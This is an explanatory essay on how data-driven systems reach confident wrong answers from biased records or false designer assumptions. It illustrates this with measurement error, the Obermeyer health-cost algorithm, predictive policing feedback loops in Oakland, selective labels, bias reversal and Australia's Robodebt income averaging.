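# Garbage in, biased out: how learning systems reach confident wrong conclusions from false premises

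## What does it mean to reason correctly from false premises?

A machine can carry out every step of a calculation correctly and still give a wrong answer because it started from wrong figures. The same is true of learning systems, the programs that work out rules from records of past cases. In his memoirs of 1864, the English mathematician Charles Babbage recalled that a member of the House of Lords and a member of the House of Commons had each asked whether his Difference Engine, a machine for calculating mathematical tables, would give right answers if he put wrong figures in. Babbage could not grasp "the kind of confusion of ideas that could provoke such a question". He did offer a partial answer, which was that his later Analytical Engine could be built so that somebody could stop it partway, turn its number wheels to other digits and still find the next calculation correct. He thought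 this property useless, since the mechanism would be locked behind glass. It would also have protected only a calculation already under way, not one that was given wrong figures at the start.

The saying "garbage in, garbage out" appeared about a century later. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* reports that a search of newspaper databases found its earliest known printed use in the *Hammond Times*, an Indiana newspaper, of 10 November 1957. Older accounts, including World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out*, start from an April 1963 story about computers at the US tax service. Nobody knows who coined the phrase. George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor, long believed he had, but he dated it to 1958 or 1959, after the Indiana report.

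The 1957 article, which Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reprints, was about Army mathematicians. One of the soldiers in it, William D. Mellin, used the phrase to describe programming mistakes more than bad data. He said that if someone programs the problem sloppily, the answer will be just as wrong, and the machine cannot correct it because it "can't think for itself". By October 1961 a Virginia newspaper was applying the phrase to the quality of the information fed into a Navy computer. Wrong data and wrong instructions have both counted as garbage ever since. In December 1961 a reader of the *Los Angeles Times* complained that data processing people had coined the saying "to defend their position", when a proper system ought to include controls that secure the right result.

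### Valid arguments and sound ones

Logicians have a more exact vocabulary for Babbage's point. A deductive argument is valid, by the definitions in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, if its form rules out a false conclusion from true premises. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. Take this argument:

> Whatever this thermometer shows is the temperature of the room.
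> The thermometer shows 21 degrees.
> Therefore the room is at 21 degrees.

The argument is valid, but if the thermometer reads two degrees high, the room is at 19 degrees rather than 21, and the argument is unsound. Rechecking the reasoning will not reveal the error, because validity depends only on the argument's form and the error is in what the first premise claims.

An argument can also be invalid even if its conclusion is true. In the encyclopedia's example, all popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, and therefore John Paul II is a pope. Every line was true while he was pope, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. By the same reasoning, the Earth would be a basketball, since all basketballs are round and the Earth is round.

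Learning systems rarely deduce their conclusions. They generalise from cases, and even perfect data would not guarantee that they are right, so the term "valid" applies to them only loosely. The closest equivalent to validity is whether the method would have reached a good answer if the data had been accurate and the designers' assumptions true. If it would have, but the actual answer is wrong, the system has reasoned correctly from a false premise. A false premise here is an inaccurate account of the world that the system takes as given from its data or its designers.

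### How a learning system fits and tests its rule

The makers of a learning system do not write out the rule it will apply. They supply records, each of which pairs some facts about a case with an answer, called the label, and a procedure that adjusts a formula until its outputs come close to the labels. An introductory text from Princeton University uses an invented study of 200 residents of the town, with their height, weekly exercise, calories eaten and weight. A simple formula for predicting weight would be

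weight ≈ a × height + b × exercise + c × calories + d

and fitting means finding the values of a, b, c and d that bring the predicted weights nearest to the recorded ones. The choice of formula is already an assumption. If the true process is not among those that the formula allows for, statisticians speak of misspecification.

The Princeton example fits the formula to 160 people, 80 percent of the records, and keeps the other 40 for a held-out test. Those 40 play no part in the fitting but come from the same records. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Researchers now judge most new methods by their held-out scores on shared public datasets, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best methods score about 99.87 percent.

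Careful developers also set aside a third portion of the data for validation. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that they fit the model on training data, choose between versions on validation data, and use the test data only after their choice is final. Even then, a small test set can mislead. If only one of 18 test cases is positive, a model that answers "negative" every time scores 17 out of 18, or 94.4 percent. This is a problem of chance, which a larger test set would fix.

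A larger test set would not correct a false premise in the records. Suppose every weight in the Princeton study came from one bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy. The formula predicts 72 kg for somebody who weighs 70 kg, the record also reads 72 kg, and the test counts the prediction as correct. Researchers often call such labels "ground truth", but *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) points out that machine learning teaching and research tend to overlook how people obtained the labels and whether anyone checked them.

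Sometimes a model is trained on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of the patient's illness. Google's *Datasets*, part of a course for developers, gives the example of a shop that wants to find bicycle owners but has no record of who owns one. It could use subscriptions to a cycling magazine or recent bicycle purchases, though some people buy bicycles as gifts. A model trained on a proxy is only as useful as the link between the proxy and its target. A held-out test does not measure that link, because it uses the same proxy for its labels.

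Many systems also state how probable their answers are. A system is well calibrated if those probabilities match the frequencies in the records used to check it. For example, of the cases it gives a 70 percent probability, about 70 in 100 should be recorded as having the outcome in question. In measurement laboratories, the word has a stricter meaning, which is to compare an instrument's readings with a measurement standard, as in the definitions that IAS (2022) issues for the calibration laboratories it accredits. The difference matters when the records are wrong. If a clerk has entered 30 of a hundred ill patients as healthy, a system that gives each of the hundred a 70 percent chance of illness is perfectly calibrated against the clerk's records, but it underestimates how many patients are ill.

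### Systematic and random error

The scale and the clerk differ from a hand that shakes. JCGM, the international committee that defines the terms of measurement, calls an error systematic if it stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats the measurement. In JCGM's companion definition a random error varies unpredictably, and its average over endless repetitions is generally taken to be zero. Any reading is then a sum:

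reading = true value + systematic error + random error

Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees high and also fluctuates randomly by half a degree either way. Averaging a hundred readings nearly eliminates the fluctuation but leaves the two-degree error. Random error has no pattern, so it tends to cancel as cases accumulate, but systematic error goes in the same direction each time, so averaging does not remove it. If the true temperature is 19 degrees, more readings from this thermometer make an observer more confident that it is 21 without bringing that estimate any closer to 19.

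Systematic error can vary with the quantity being measured. In diet surveys, people who eat a lot tend to under-report and people who eat little tend to over-report. The National Cancer Institute's *Types of Measurement Error* describes this pattern as a flattened slope. Surveying the same people on several days averages out daily variation in what they eat, but it doesn't correct the flattening. To do that, the institute says, researchers need a reference instrument, a measure that they can assume to be unbiased, and such measures exist for only a few components of food.

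A systematic error is easy to correct once its size is known. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, the correction is to subtract two degrees. Finding the error is harder. Iowa State University teaches its agronomy students that seeing a pattern in the error requires some knowledge of what the true value should be. That knowledge has to come from an external anchor, which is a measurement of the truth that does not pass through the suspect data or the system trained on it. A glass of melting ice can be the anchor for a thermometer, because the ice is at 0 degrees and the faulty instrument reads 2. A second thermometer from the same bad batch would not help, because it would also read 2. The two thermometers would have a shared error, which is the same mistake made by two or more systems or judges.

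### Three failures in one cold room

People often blame a wrong result on "the data" or "the algorithm" without knowing which of several things went wrong. A heater shows how different the causes can be. Its controller averages three temperature readings from around a room and switches the heater on if the average is below 21 degrees. The true temperatures are 18, 19 and 20, so the heater should come on.

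| Failure | Readings | Average computed | Instruction | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 20, 21, 22 (each two degrees high) | 21, correct for these readings | Keep the room at 21 | Off |
| Faulty inference | 18, 19, 20 (accurate) | 21, because the controller adds them to 63 instead of 57 | Keep the room at 21 | Off |
| Wrong objective | 18, 19, 20 (accurate) | 19, correct | Burn as little fuel as possible | Off |

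In all three cases, someone entering the room would find it at 19 degrees with the heater off. The ice test finds the fault in the thermometers, redoing the sum finds the fault in the arithmetic, and reading the instruction finds the fault in the objective, but each check misses the other two faults. Faults can also hide one another. If the thermometers read two degrees high and the controller makes its sum six too low, the average comes out at the correct 19 degrees and the heater works as it should. If an engineer then fixes only the arithmetic, the heater will stay off when the room is too cold.

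Better evidence does not correct a wrong objective. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) treat a system's goal, data and model as separate choices. They observe that people who reject the goal will not accept a model that advances it, and that more data do not settle a conflict between goals.

The distinction between a false premise and a wrong objective is less firm than it looks in the table. The heater's designer may have chosen to save fuel because they sincerely believed the occupants wanted to. The controller then has the wrong objective because its designer had a false premise about people's wishes, not about the temperature. Proxy labels blur the distinction in the same way. If illness is what matters, a system trained to predict cost has the wrong target because somebody assumed that cost tracks illness. Which description fits depends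 on whether we consider the program alone or together with the people who built it.

### Why "biased out" differs from "garbage out"

"Garbage" suggests output that anyone would throw away. Some early failures were that obvious. One example, according to Atlas Obscura, was the loss in 1962 of Mariner 1, an 18-million-dollar spacecraft, because of a mistake in copying out a piece of mathematics. If someone had randomly shuffled the weights in the Princeton study, the failure would have been nearly as obvious, because the fitted formula would have predicted the held-out weights badly.

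If a system is trained on weights from a scale that reads two kilograms heavy, it learns the error too, because fitting picks up whatever is regular in the records, and a systematic error is regular. Fitting does not separate regularities in the world from regularities in how people recorded it, so the finished system gives orderly, plausible answers and does well on its test. "Biased out" describes this result better than "garbage out", and biased output is more dangerous because people are inclined to believe it. *GIGO*, an entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, records "Garbage In, Gospel Out" as a sardonic variant of the saying that refers to this habit of trust.

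Danks and London (2017) warn in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that people who see only the finished model or its behaviour may never learn that it was trained on biased data. They imagine a self-driving car that is meant for use throughout the United States but trained only on data from Pittsburgh. The car may learn local driving customs as if they held everywhere, and it could still show no bias when measured against how people drive in Pittsburgh.

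In everyday speech, calling something biased usually means calling it unfair. Danks and London use the word in an older, more neutral sense, for any deviation from a standard, so something can deviate from a statistical standard while meeting a moral one. The thermometer's bias, for example, is not unfair to anyone. Statisticians even choose biased estimation methods on purpose, because those methods can give steadier results on small samples.

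Unfairness can also occur without statistical bias. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, where the data may accurately record an objectionable social arrangement. Their example is crime. Arrest records measure it poorly because some groups are more likely than others to be arrested for the same act, so the records are both statistically biased and unfair. If someone could measure crime perfectly, the data would have no statistical bias but would still reflect any injustice in how crimes were defined. Better measurement cannot remove that injustice, and sometimes the remedy is to use less representative data. Danks and London describe a system for allocating health care whose makers might deliberately train it on data that differ from the present population, because they want to change the present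 distribution.

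## How does data come to misdescribe the world?

People usually keep records for purposes other than training a learning system. Insurers record what they pay for, police officers record the arrests they make, and banks record whether their borrowers repaid. What each leaves out depends on how the institution works, so the gaps cause systematic errors. These errors can come from the choice of label, who gets into the records, decisions that leave some outcomes unknown, or a system's influence on its own future training data. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that identifying the source of an error requires examining how the data were generated.

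### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these tools.

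The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital treats this prediction as a score for how much care the patient needs. Patients above the 97th percentile qualify for the programme automatically. Those above the 55th are referred to their primary care doctor, who considers whether they would benefit.

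Outside researchers can rarely see a commercial algorithm's inputs or its label, so they have to guess why it treats groups differently. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, scores, label and later health data for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They linked each score to the patient's health records and counted active chronic illnesses. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 such illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

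When the researchers compared the same scores with costs, the disparity almost vanished. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The software was well calibrated for both groups against cost, the label it had learned. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and the software scored that lower spending as lower need. All of the patients had insurance, but the researchers point out that transport, work and child care can still keep poorer people from using it, and that mistrust of doctors or discrimination by them may reduce care further.

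To test the label, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk in a held-out third of the data.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
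| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The proportion of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the model trained on the first label to the model trained on the last. A comparison of the models' overall accuracy might show little difference, because each did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others.

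The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the data and the fitting procedure but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the published study does not name the company, and eight of the largest American health insurers declined to comment on the findings.

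The doctors who review the scores did not make up for the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If it had picked those with the most predicted illness at each score, the figure would have been 26.9 percent.

There were reasons to choose cost as the label. One aim of the programmes is to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used tools, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A count of chronic illnesses is also a proxy, because a doctor has to diagnose each illness before it enters the record. If Black patients had less access to doctors, the count probably missed more of their illnesses, and the true gap may have been wider than 26.3 percent.

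Guerdan and colleagues describe a thought experiment, the Oracle Test, that separates this kind of error from poor prediction. The test is to imagine a model that predicts its label perfectly and identify the concerns that would remain. In the hospital example, nearly all of them would, because a perfect forecast of costs would still rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient whose care cost more.

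### Who gets into the records

Records can also mislead when every entry in them is true. A drug arrest in a police database did take place, but police record mainly the offences they witness or that somebody reports to them. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied how far this distorts the picture of drug crime in Oakland, California. Nobody had a complete record of drug offences to compare with the arrests, so they estimated how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. They did this by combining a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

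The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of crime-forecasting software. The algorithm was adapted from models of earthquakes, in which one shock raises the chance of more shocks nearby. For each day of 2011, it marked the map squares with the highest predicted crime. If the police had followed it, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal. The locations in the Oakland records were enough to reproduce the pattern of the arrests, even though PredPol's founders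 had called the algorithm race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes.

The comparison depends on several assumptions. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's own summary, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, notes one, that drug users commit drug crimes where they live. If buyers travel to a few street markets, offences are more concentrated than the estimates suggest. National survey rates may not fit Oakland exactly, and some people conceal drug use from surveys. These problems could shrink the gap, but it is hard to see how they could account for a difference of 200 to one.

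### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants commit crimes before trial only if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The rejected applicants and jailed defendants appear in the records, unlike the unseen drug offences in Oakland, but nobody can record how those people would have behaved if the decision had gone the other way.

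Suppose that 100 loan applicants look identical on paper. A loan officer meets them all, notices things that nobody writes down, and lends to the 50 who seem most reliable. Of these, 45 repay. Only 25 of the other 50 would have repaid. A model trained on the completed loans learns that applicants with this paperwork repay 90 percent of the time, but the true figure for all 100 is 70 percent. Testing the model on held-out loans would also give 90 percent, because the officer chose those borrowers too. If the bank then lends to everyone with the same paperwork, it will see 30 defaults in every hundred loans instead of the 10 it expected.

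Applicants, as well as officials, can do the selecting. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives two examples in which unrecorded information probably matters: judges deciding whom to release, and applicants deciding whether to accept a lender's terms.

The bank's records do limit what the true repayment rate can be. If none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the rate for all 100 is 45 percent, and if all of them would have, it is 95 percent. Statisticians call this partial identification because the data narrow the answer to a range but not to a single figure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such results for algorithms that compete with a better-informed judge. To get single figures, it has to assume that selection was as good as random among people with the same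 recorded facts, and that everyone had some chance of being selected. The loan officer's private impressions violate the first assumption.

A common correction is to give more weight to the kinds of cases that rarely appear in the data. If a bank lends to one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each of those borrowers counts ten times. But if it lends to none of them, there are no borrowers to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the decision-makers saw only the recorded facts. It proposes using experts' decisions as labels for cases on which they consistently agree. This supplies the missing labels, but if the experts share an error, the model will learn it.

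A dataset can have both a poor proxy and selective labels. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a university that wants to admit students by their potential. It cannot observe potential, so it trains a model to predict university grades. Equally able students may get different grades because of discrimination, and the university has grades only for the students it admitted. The paper assumes that potential is spread equally across social groups, which neither the grades nor the admissions could confirm or refute.

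Decisions can also change the outcomes that get recorded. If doctors treat the patients at highest risk and the treatment works, those patients survive, and the records make their condition look mild. One well-known model rated asthma as protective against death from pneumonia for this reason. Guerdan and colleagues cite work showing that models trained on such records underestimate the risk of the people who would benefit most from help. A programme that relied on such a model would then pass over the patients it could help most.

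### Systems that produce their own data

Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches, predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report a common explanation, which is that Google had begun to suggest flu-related searches to people who did not have flu, and the service treated the resulting searches as signs of illness.

Predictive policing can create a similar loop. The software sends officers to an area, the officers find crime there, and their reports go into the next day's training data. Lum and Isaac simulated this for Oakland, assuming that officers find 20 percent more crime wherever the software sends them. The algorithm steadily raised its estimate of the probability that most crime lay in the places it had already marked.

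*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the feedback loop to a model simple enough to solve. A town has two areas, A and B, and one police officer. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each morning somebody draws a ball, and the officer goes to the matching area. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

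Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first crime turns up in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the officer's chance of going to A next rises from one half to two thirds. If another crime turns up there, the chance rises to three quarters. Each new ball matters less as balls accumulate, so the shares eventually settle, but from this starting point every long-run split between the areas is equally likely.

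A longer history makes the outcome less random but not more accurate. Suppose the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones only because officers used to patrol A more. A's long-run share will then average 60 percent and usually fall between 50 and 70, although the correct share is 50. The officer gathers no evidence about the area he doesn't visit, so the old imbalance in patrols keeps looking like a difference in crime.

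If the rates differ, the loop exaggerates the difference. Suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to B 11 percent. When visits are evenly split, B produces 11 of every 21 new records, or 52.4 percent, which matches its share of the crime. But the officer then visits B more often because of those records. Once B gets 60 percent of the visits, it produces 62.3 percent of the new records, and at 90 percent of the visits it produces 90.8 percent. B's share of new records always exceeds its share of visits, so both keep rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the limit the officer goes only to B.

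Approaching that limit can take a very long time. By the same arithmetic, an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour would need about 8,650 black balls before B's share reached 60 percent, and about three trillion before it reached 90 percent. Larger differences in crime speed up the process, as does discarding old records, which makes the new ones count for more.

An urn model simulated how police patrols would be divided between two areas of Oakland. The area with the most recorded drug incidents started with 609 balls and the second-highest area started with 379, and each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing after every round. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7 percent of patrols to the first area, but the model moved towards sending all of them there.

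Residents also report crimes, wherever the patrols are, and these reports limit the feedback loop. Suppose crime rates are 10 percent in A and 20 percent in B, reports match the true rates, and the model gives equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries. B should get 66.7 percent of the patrols. The formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives it 73.2 percent, which is too high but far from a runaway. As they say, the assumption that reports match the true rates is generous, since people in some areas report crime less readily than people in others.

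Their correction is to discard recorded crimes in proportion to how often the police visit an area. Suppose officers make 90 visits to area A and 10 to area B, and each visit has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime. They will record about nine crimes in A and one in B. If the department drops 90 percent of the records from A and 10 percent of those from B, each area is left with 0.9 records on average, which removes the false difference. The filter was tested on PredPol's inputs in 300 simulations of a year of policing. Without it, the predictions varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the right ratio. With it, they fluctuated noisily around the right ratio. The filter corrects for where the police went, but not for officers or residents overlooking more crime in one area than in another.

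In Los Angeles, PredPol forecast property crime, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. Victims have more reason to report property crime than drug crime, so the feedback loop may have been weaker there. The city's police dropped PredPol in spring 2020 after years of criticism. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland's council did the same in January 2021.

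### When bias in the data helps the group it was against

In the hospital and in Oakland, the error fell on people who were already worse off, which fits the refrain "bias in, bias out". Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that the opposite can happen. In their model, police officers decide whom to search for contraband. The officers see everything that will go into the record, plus things that won't, such as how a person behaves. They search white pedestrians if the chance of finding contraband is at least c, and Black pedestrians if it is at least c − τ, where τ measures the officers' bias. The larger τ is, the less evidence they need to search a Black pedestrian.

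Suppose 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians have the same recorded characteristics. In each group, 20 people behave in a way that implies a 50 percent chance of carrying contraband, 30 in a way that implies 20 percent, and 50 in a way that implies 4 percent, so each group has 18 expected carriers. Officers search white pedestrians when the implied chance is at least 40 percent, so they search 20 people and find contraband on 10.

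If officers apply a threshold of 10 percent to Black pedestrians, they search 50 and find contraband on 16. The success rate is 50 percent for white pedestrians and 32 percent for Black pedestrians, so an algorithm trained on these searches will rate Black pedestrians as the lower risk. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. Both ratings are too high because officers searched the people who looked most suspicious. The overestimate is smaller for Black pedestrians because bias made officers less selective about whom they searched in that group.

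The result changes if the algorithm is trained on a different label. It might learn to predict the officers' decision to search, or learn from everybody, counting unsearched people as carrying nothing. The table gives the risk score each version would assign in this example.

| What the algorithm predicts | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians, same 40% threshold | Black pedestrians, 10% threshold | Black pedestrians, everyone searched |
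|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 50% | 50% | 32% | 18% |
| A search, among everyone | 20% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Contraband found, among everyone, with unsearched people counted as carrying none | 10% | 10% | 16% | 18% |

Across the top row, the score for Black pedestrians falls as the officers become more biased. In the other two rows it rises, so those algorithms inherit the bias. The officers and pedestrians are the same in all three rows. In the top row, bias affects only who enters the data, and each label is true. In the lower rows, everyone enters the data, and bias affects the label.

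The last row describes a common situation. According to the paper, some medical models count untested patients as not having the disease. In much the same way, a drug offence that no officer saw counts as no offence in the Oakland arrest records, so more patrols in a neighbourhood raised its predicted crime.

Reversal also occurs when bias keeps people out of the data. Suppose a manager hires white applicants who have at least a 60 percent chance of doing well but demands 80 percent from Black applicants. The Black applicants the manager hires will be better on average in ways the application form does not show. An algorithm trained on the performance of past employees will then overrate Black applicants, and the more biased the manager was, the more it will overrate them. An algorithm trained instead to copy the manager's hiring decisions would have turned the same applicants away.

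Reversal requires that outcomes be visible only for the people selected, that decision-makers hold one group to a different threshold, and that they know something relevant that the records lack. If officers knew nothing beyond the records, they would search all or none of the people with identical records, and the success rate among those searched would be the true rate. The outcome label must also be accurate. If officers plant evidence on one group or overlook it on another, the theorem no longer applies. It compares algorithms trained on more biased and less biased decisions, and Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether either algorithm is fair. They also leave other sources of discrimination, such as stereotypes that distort an officer's estimate of risk, to future work.

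They tested the theory on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which cover more than four million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They kept only the stops that led to a search and split these in two. They fitted a model on one half to predict contraband from the recorded facts and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object". In the other half, they treated a person as unsearched if the model's predicted risk for that person fell below a threshold.

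The researchers created datasets with different amounts of bias by setting different thresholds for Black and white pedestrians. In every dataset, half of the people counted as searched, but the share of searches that fell on Black pedestrians ranged from 80 to 95 percent. The researchers then hid the officers' reasons and trained algorithms on each dataset with all three labels. As bias increased, algorithms trained on contraband among those searched placed fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk, while those trained on the other two labels placed more there.

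The simulation shows that the reversal can appear in records of real people, with ordinary statistical methods. But the researchers introduced the extra bias themselves, and they started from people whom officers had already chosen to search. Nobody knows what the police would have found on the people they didn't search, so the simulation cannot show which way an algorithm trained on the original records would have erred.

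Knowing that the officers were biased is therefore not enough to correct an algorithm trained on their records. In the example with the 10 percent threshold, both groups carry contraband equally often, so any gap between their scores is false. Somebody who assumes that the algorithm inherited the officers' bias might lower all of its scores for Black pedestrians. This would narrow the gap if the algorithm had learned to predict searches, with scores of 50 percent for Black pedestrians and 20 for white. But it would widen the gap if the algorithm had learned from contraband among people searched, with scores of 32 percent for Black pedestrians and 50 for white. Choosing the right correction requires knowing what the label records and how people were selected to get one.

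## What happens when the designers supply the false assumption?

A system can also go wrong with accurate records if its designers build a false assumption into how it uses them. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme, widely known as Robodebt, that took a person's true pay over a long period and assumed they had earned it in equal amounts every fortnight. Officials, not a learning algorithm, chose this rule, and a computer applied it to people who had received welfare payments.

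### A year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

Australian law bases income support on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that people get help when their pay is low. Recipients declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services. Employers reported pay to the tax office, but did not have to specify when in the financial year it was earned. For years the department had compared the two records and treated a large mismatch as a reason to investigate. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting recipients and, where necessary, employers before deciding that anyone owed money.

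The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, described the replacement process in an overview that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. A mismatch now led to a letter telling the recipient to explain it online. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the program divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period. For each fortnight in which this average exceeded what the person could earn before losing benefit, the program recorded an overpayment. The department then demanded the money back and could add a 10 percent penalty.

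Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight in the first half of a year, 26,000 in total, and nothing in the second half. They claim a benefit only in the second half and truthfully declare no income. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200 in that fortnight.

| | Each of 13 fortnights in work | Each of 13 fortnights without work | Whole year |
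|---|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $2,000 | $0 | $26,000 |
| Pay after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 | $26,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | $600 | $7,800 |
| Benefit that the averaged pay allows | None claimed | $200 | $2,600 |

The program would calculate a debt of 5,200 dollars, or 5,720 with the penalty, although this person owes nothing. The division is correct and the averaged pay adds up to the tax office's total, so checking the sum against the tax record would not reveal a mistake. Such errors would not cancel out over many cases, because averaging raises the recorded pay in every fortnight when a person earned less than their average, which is when people are most likely to need benefits.

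The assumption was false for nearly everyone. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data for the commission. According to ANU Reporter, he found that almost nobody's earnings were completely stable. In Austaxpolicy, he singled out students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

The department had evidence of this before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records an internal analysis from 2014 in which just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff worked out by hand. The method therefore almost never gave the right amount, but the figure includes even small differences, so it does not mean that 95 percent of people owed nothing.

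### Who objected, and how the scheme ended

The government planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and expected gross savings of 1.1 billion Australian dollars. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

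Averaging was so common partly because many people, about 60 percent in the 2015 pilots, did not respond. Letters about old payments often went to old addresses. People who wanted to dispute a figure needed payslips from up to five years before, although the department's website had advised keeping them for only six months. Others went online and confirmed the employer's total because it was correct, but nobody had warned them that the program would then average it. The system also had ordinary faults, such as counting wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name, but fixing those would not have stopped the averaging.

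Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised in late 2014 that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. A minute to ministers in February 2015 so mentioned a need for new legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

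Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her superiors in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department a year later. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, told the minister that averaging was producing inaccurate debts. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where recipients could challenge decisions, set debts aside because an average could not prove what anyone had earned. The department corrected those cases without appealing, but continued to average other recipients' pay.

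Part of the public dispute was about the wrong number. The department disclosed that about 80 percent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20 percent the error rate. Neither figure measured accuracy, because averaging had produced many of the debts in the 80 percent.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". The Ombudsman came close to finding the argument valid in the logician's sense, since the debts followed from the tax figures and the rule, but that did not make the argument sound. Ministers nevertheless cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful and appropriate. The royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, first by withholding the 2014 legal advice and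 then by giving a false account of how the department had responded to it.

In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in draft that averaging was not allowed, and the Department of Social Services never had it finalised. Two Federal Court cases in 2019 forced the government to address the question. In the first, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. That September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged pay could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government settled the second case, and the court declared that averaged income alone could not show that a debt existed.

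In November 2019, the minister ended the practice of raising debts based solely on averaging. The government later refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off 1.751 billion dollars in debts. Some recipients had probably received too much, but averaging could not identify them or the amounts they owed. The commission judged the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. It recommended that officials document the basis for the assumptions behind such budget measures and give the finance department enough information to test them.

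### The same assumption in Michigan

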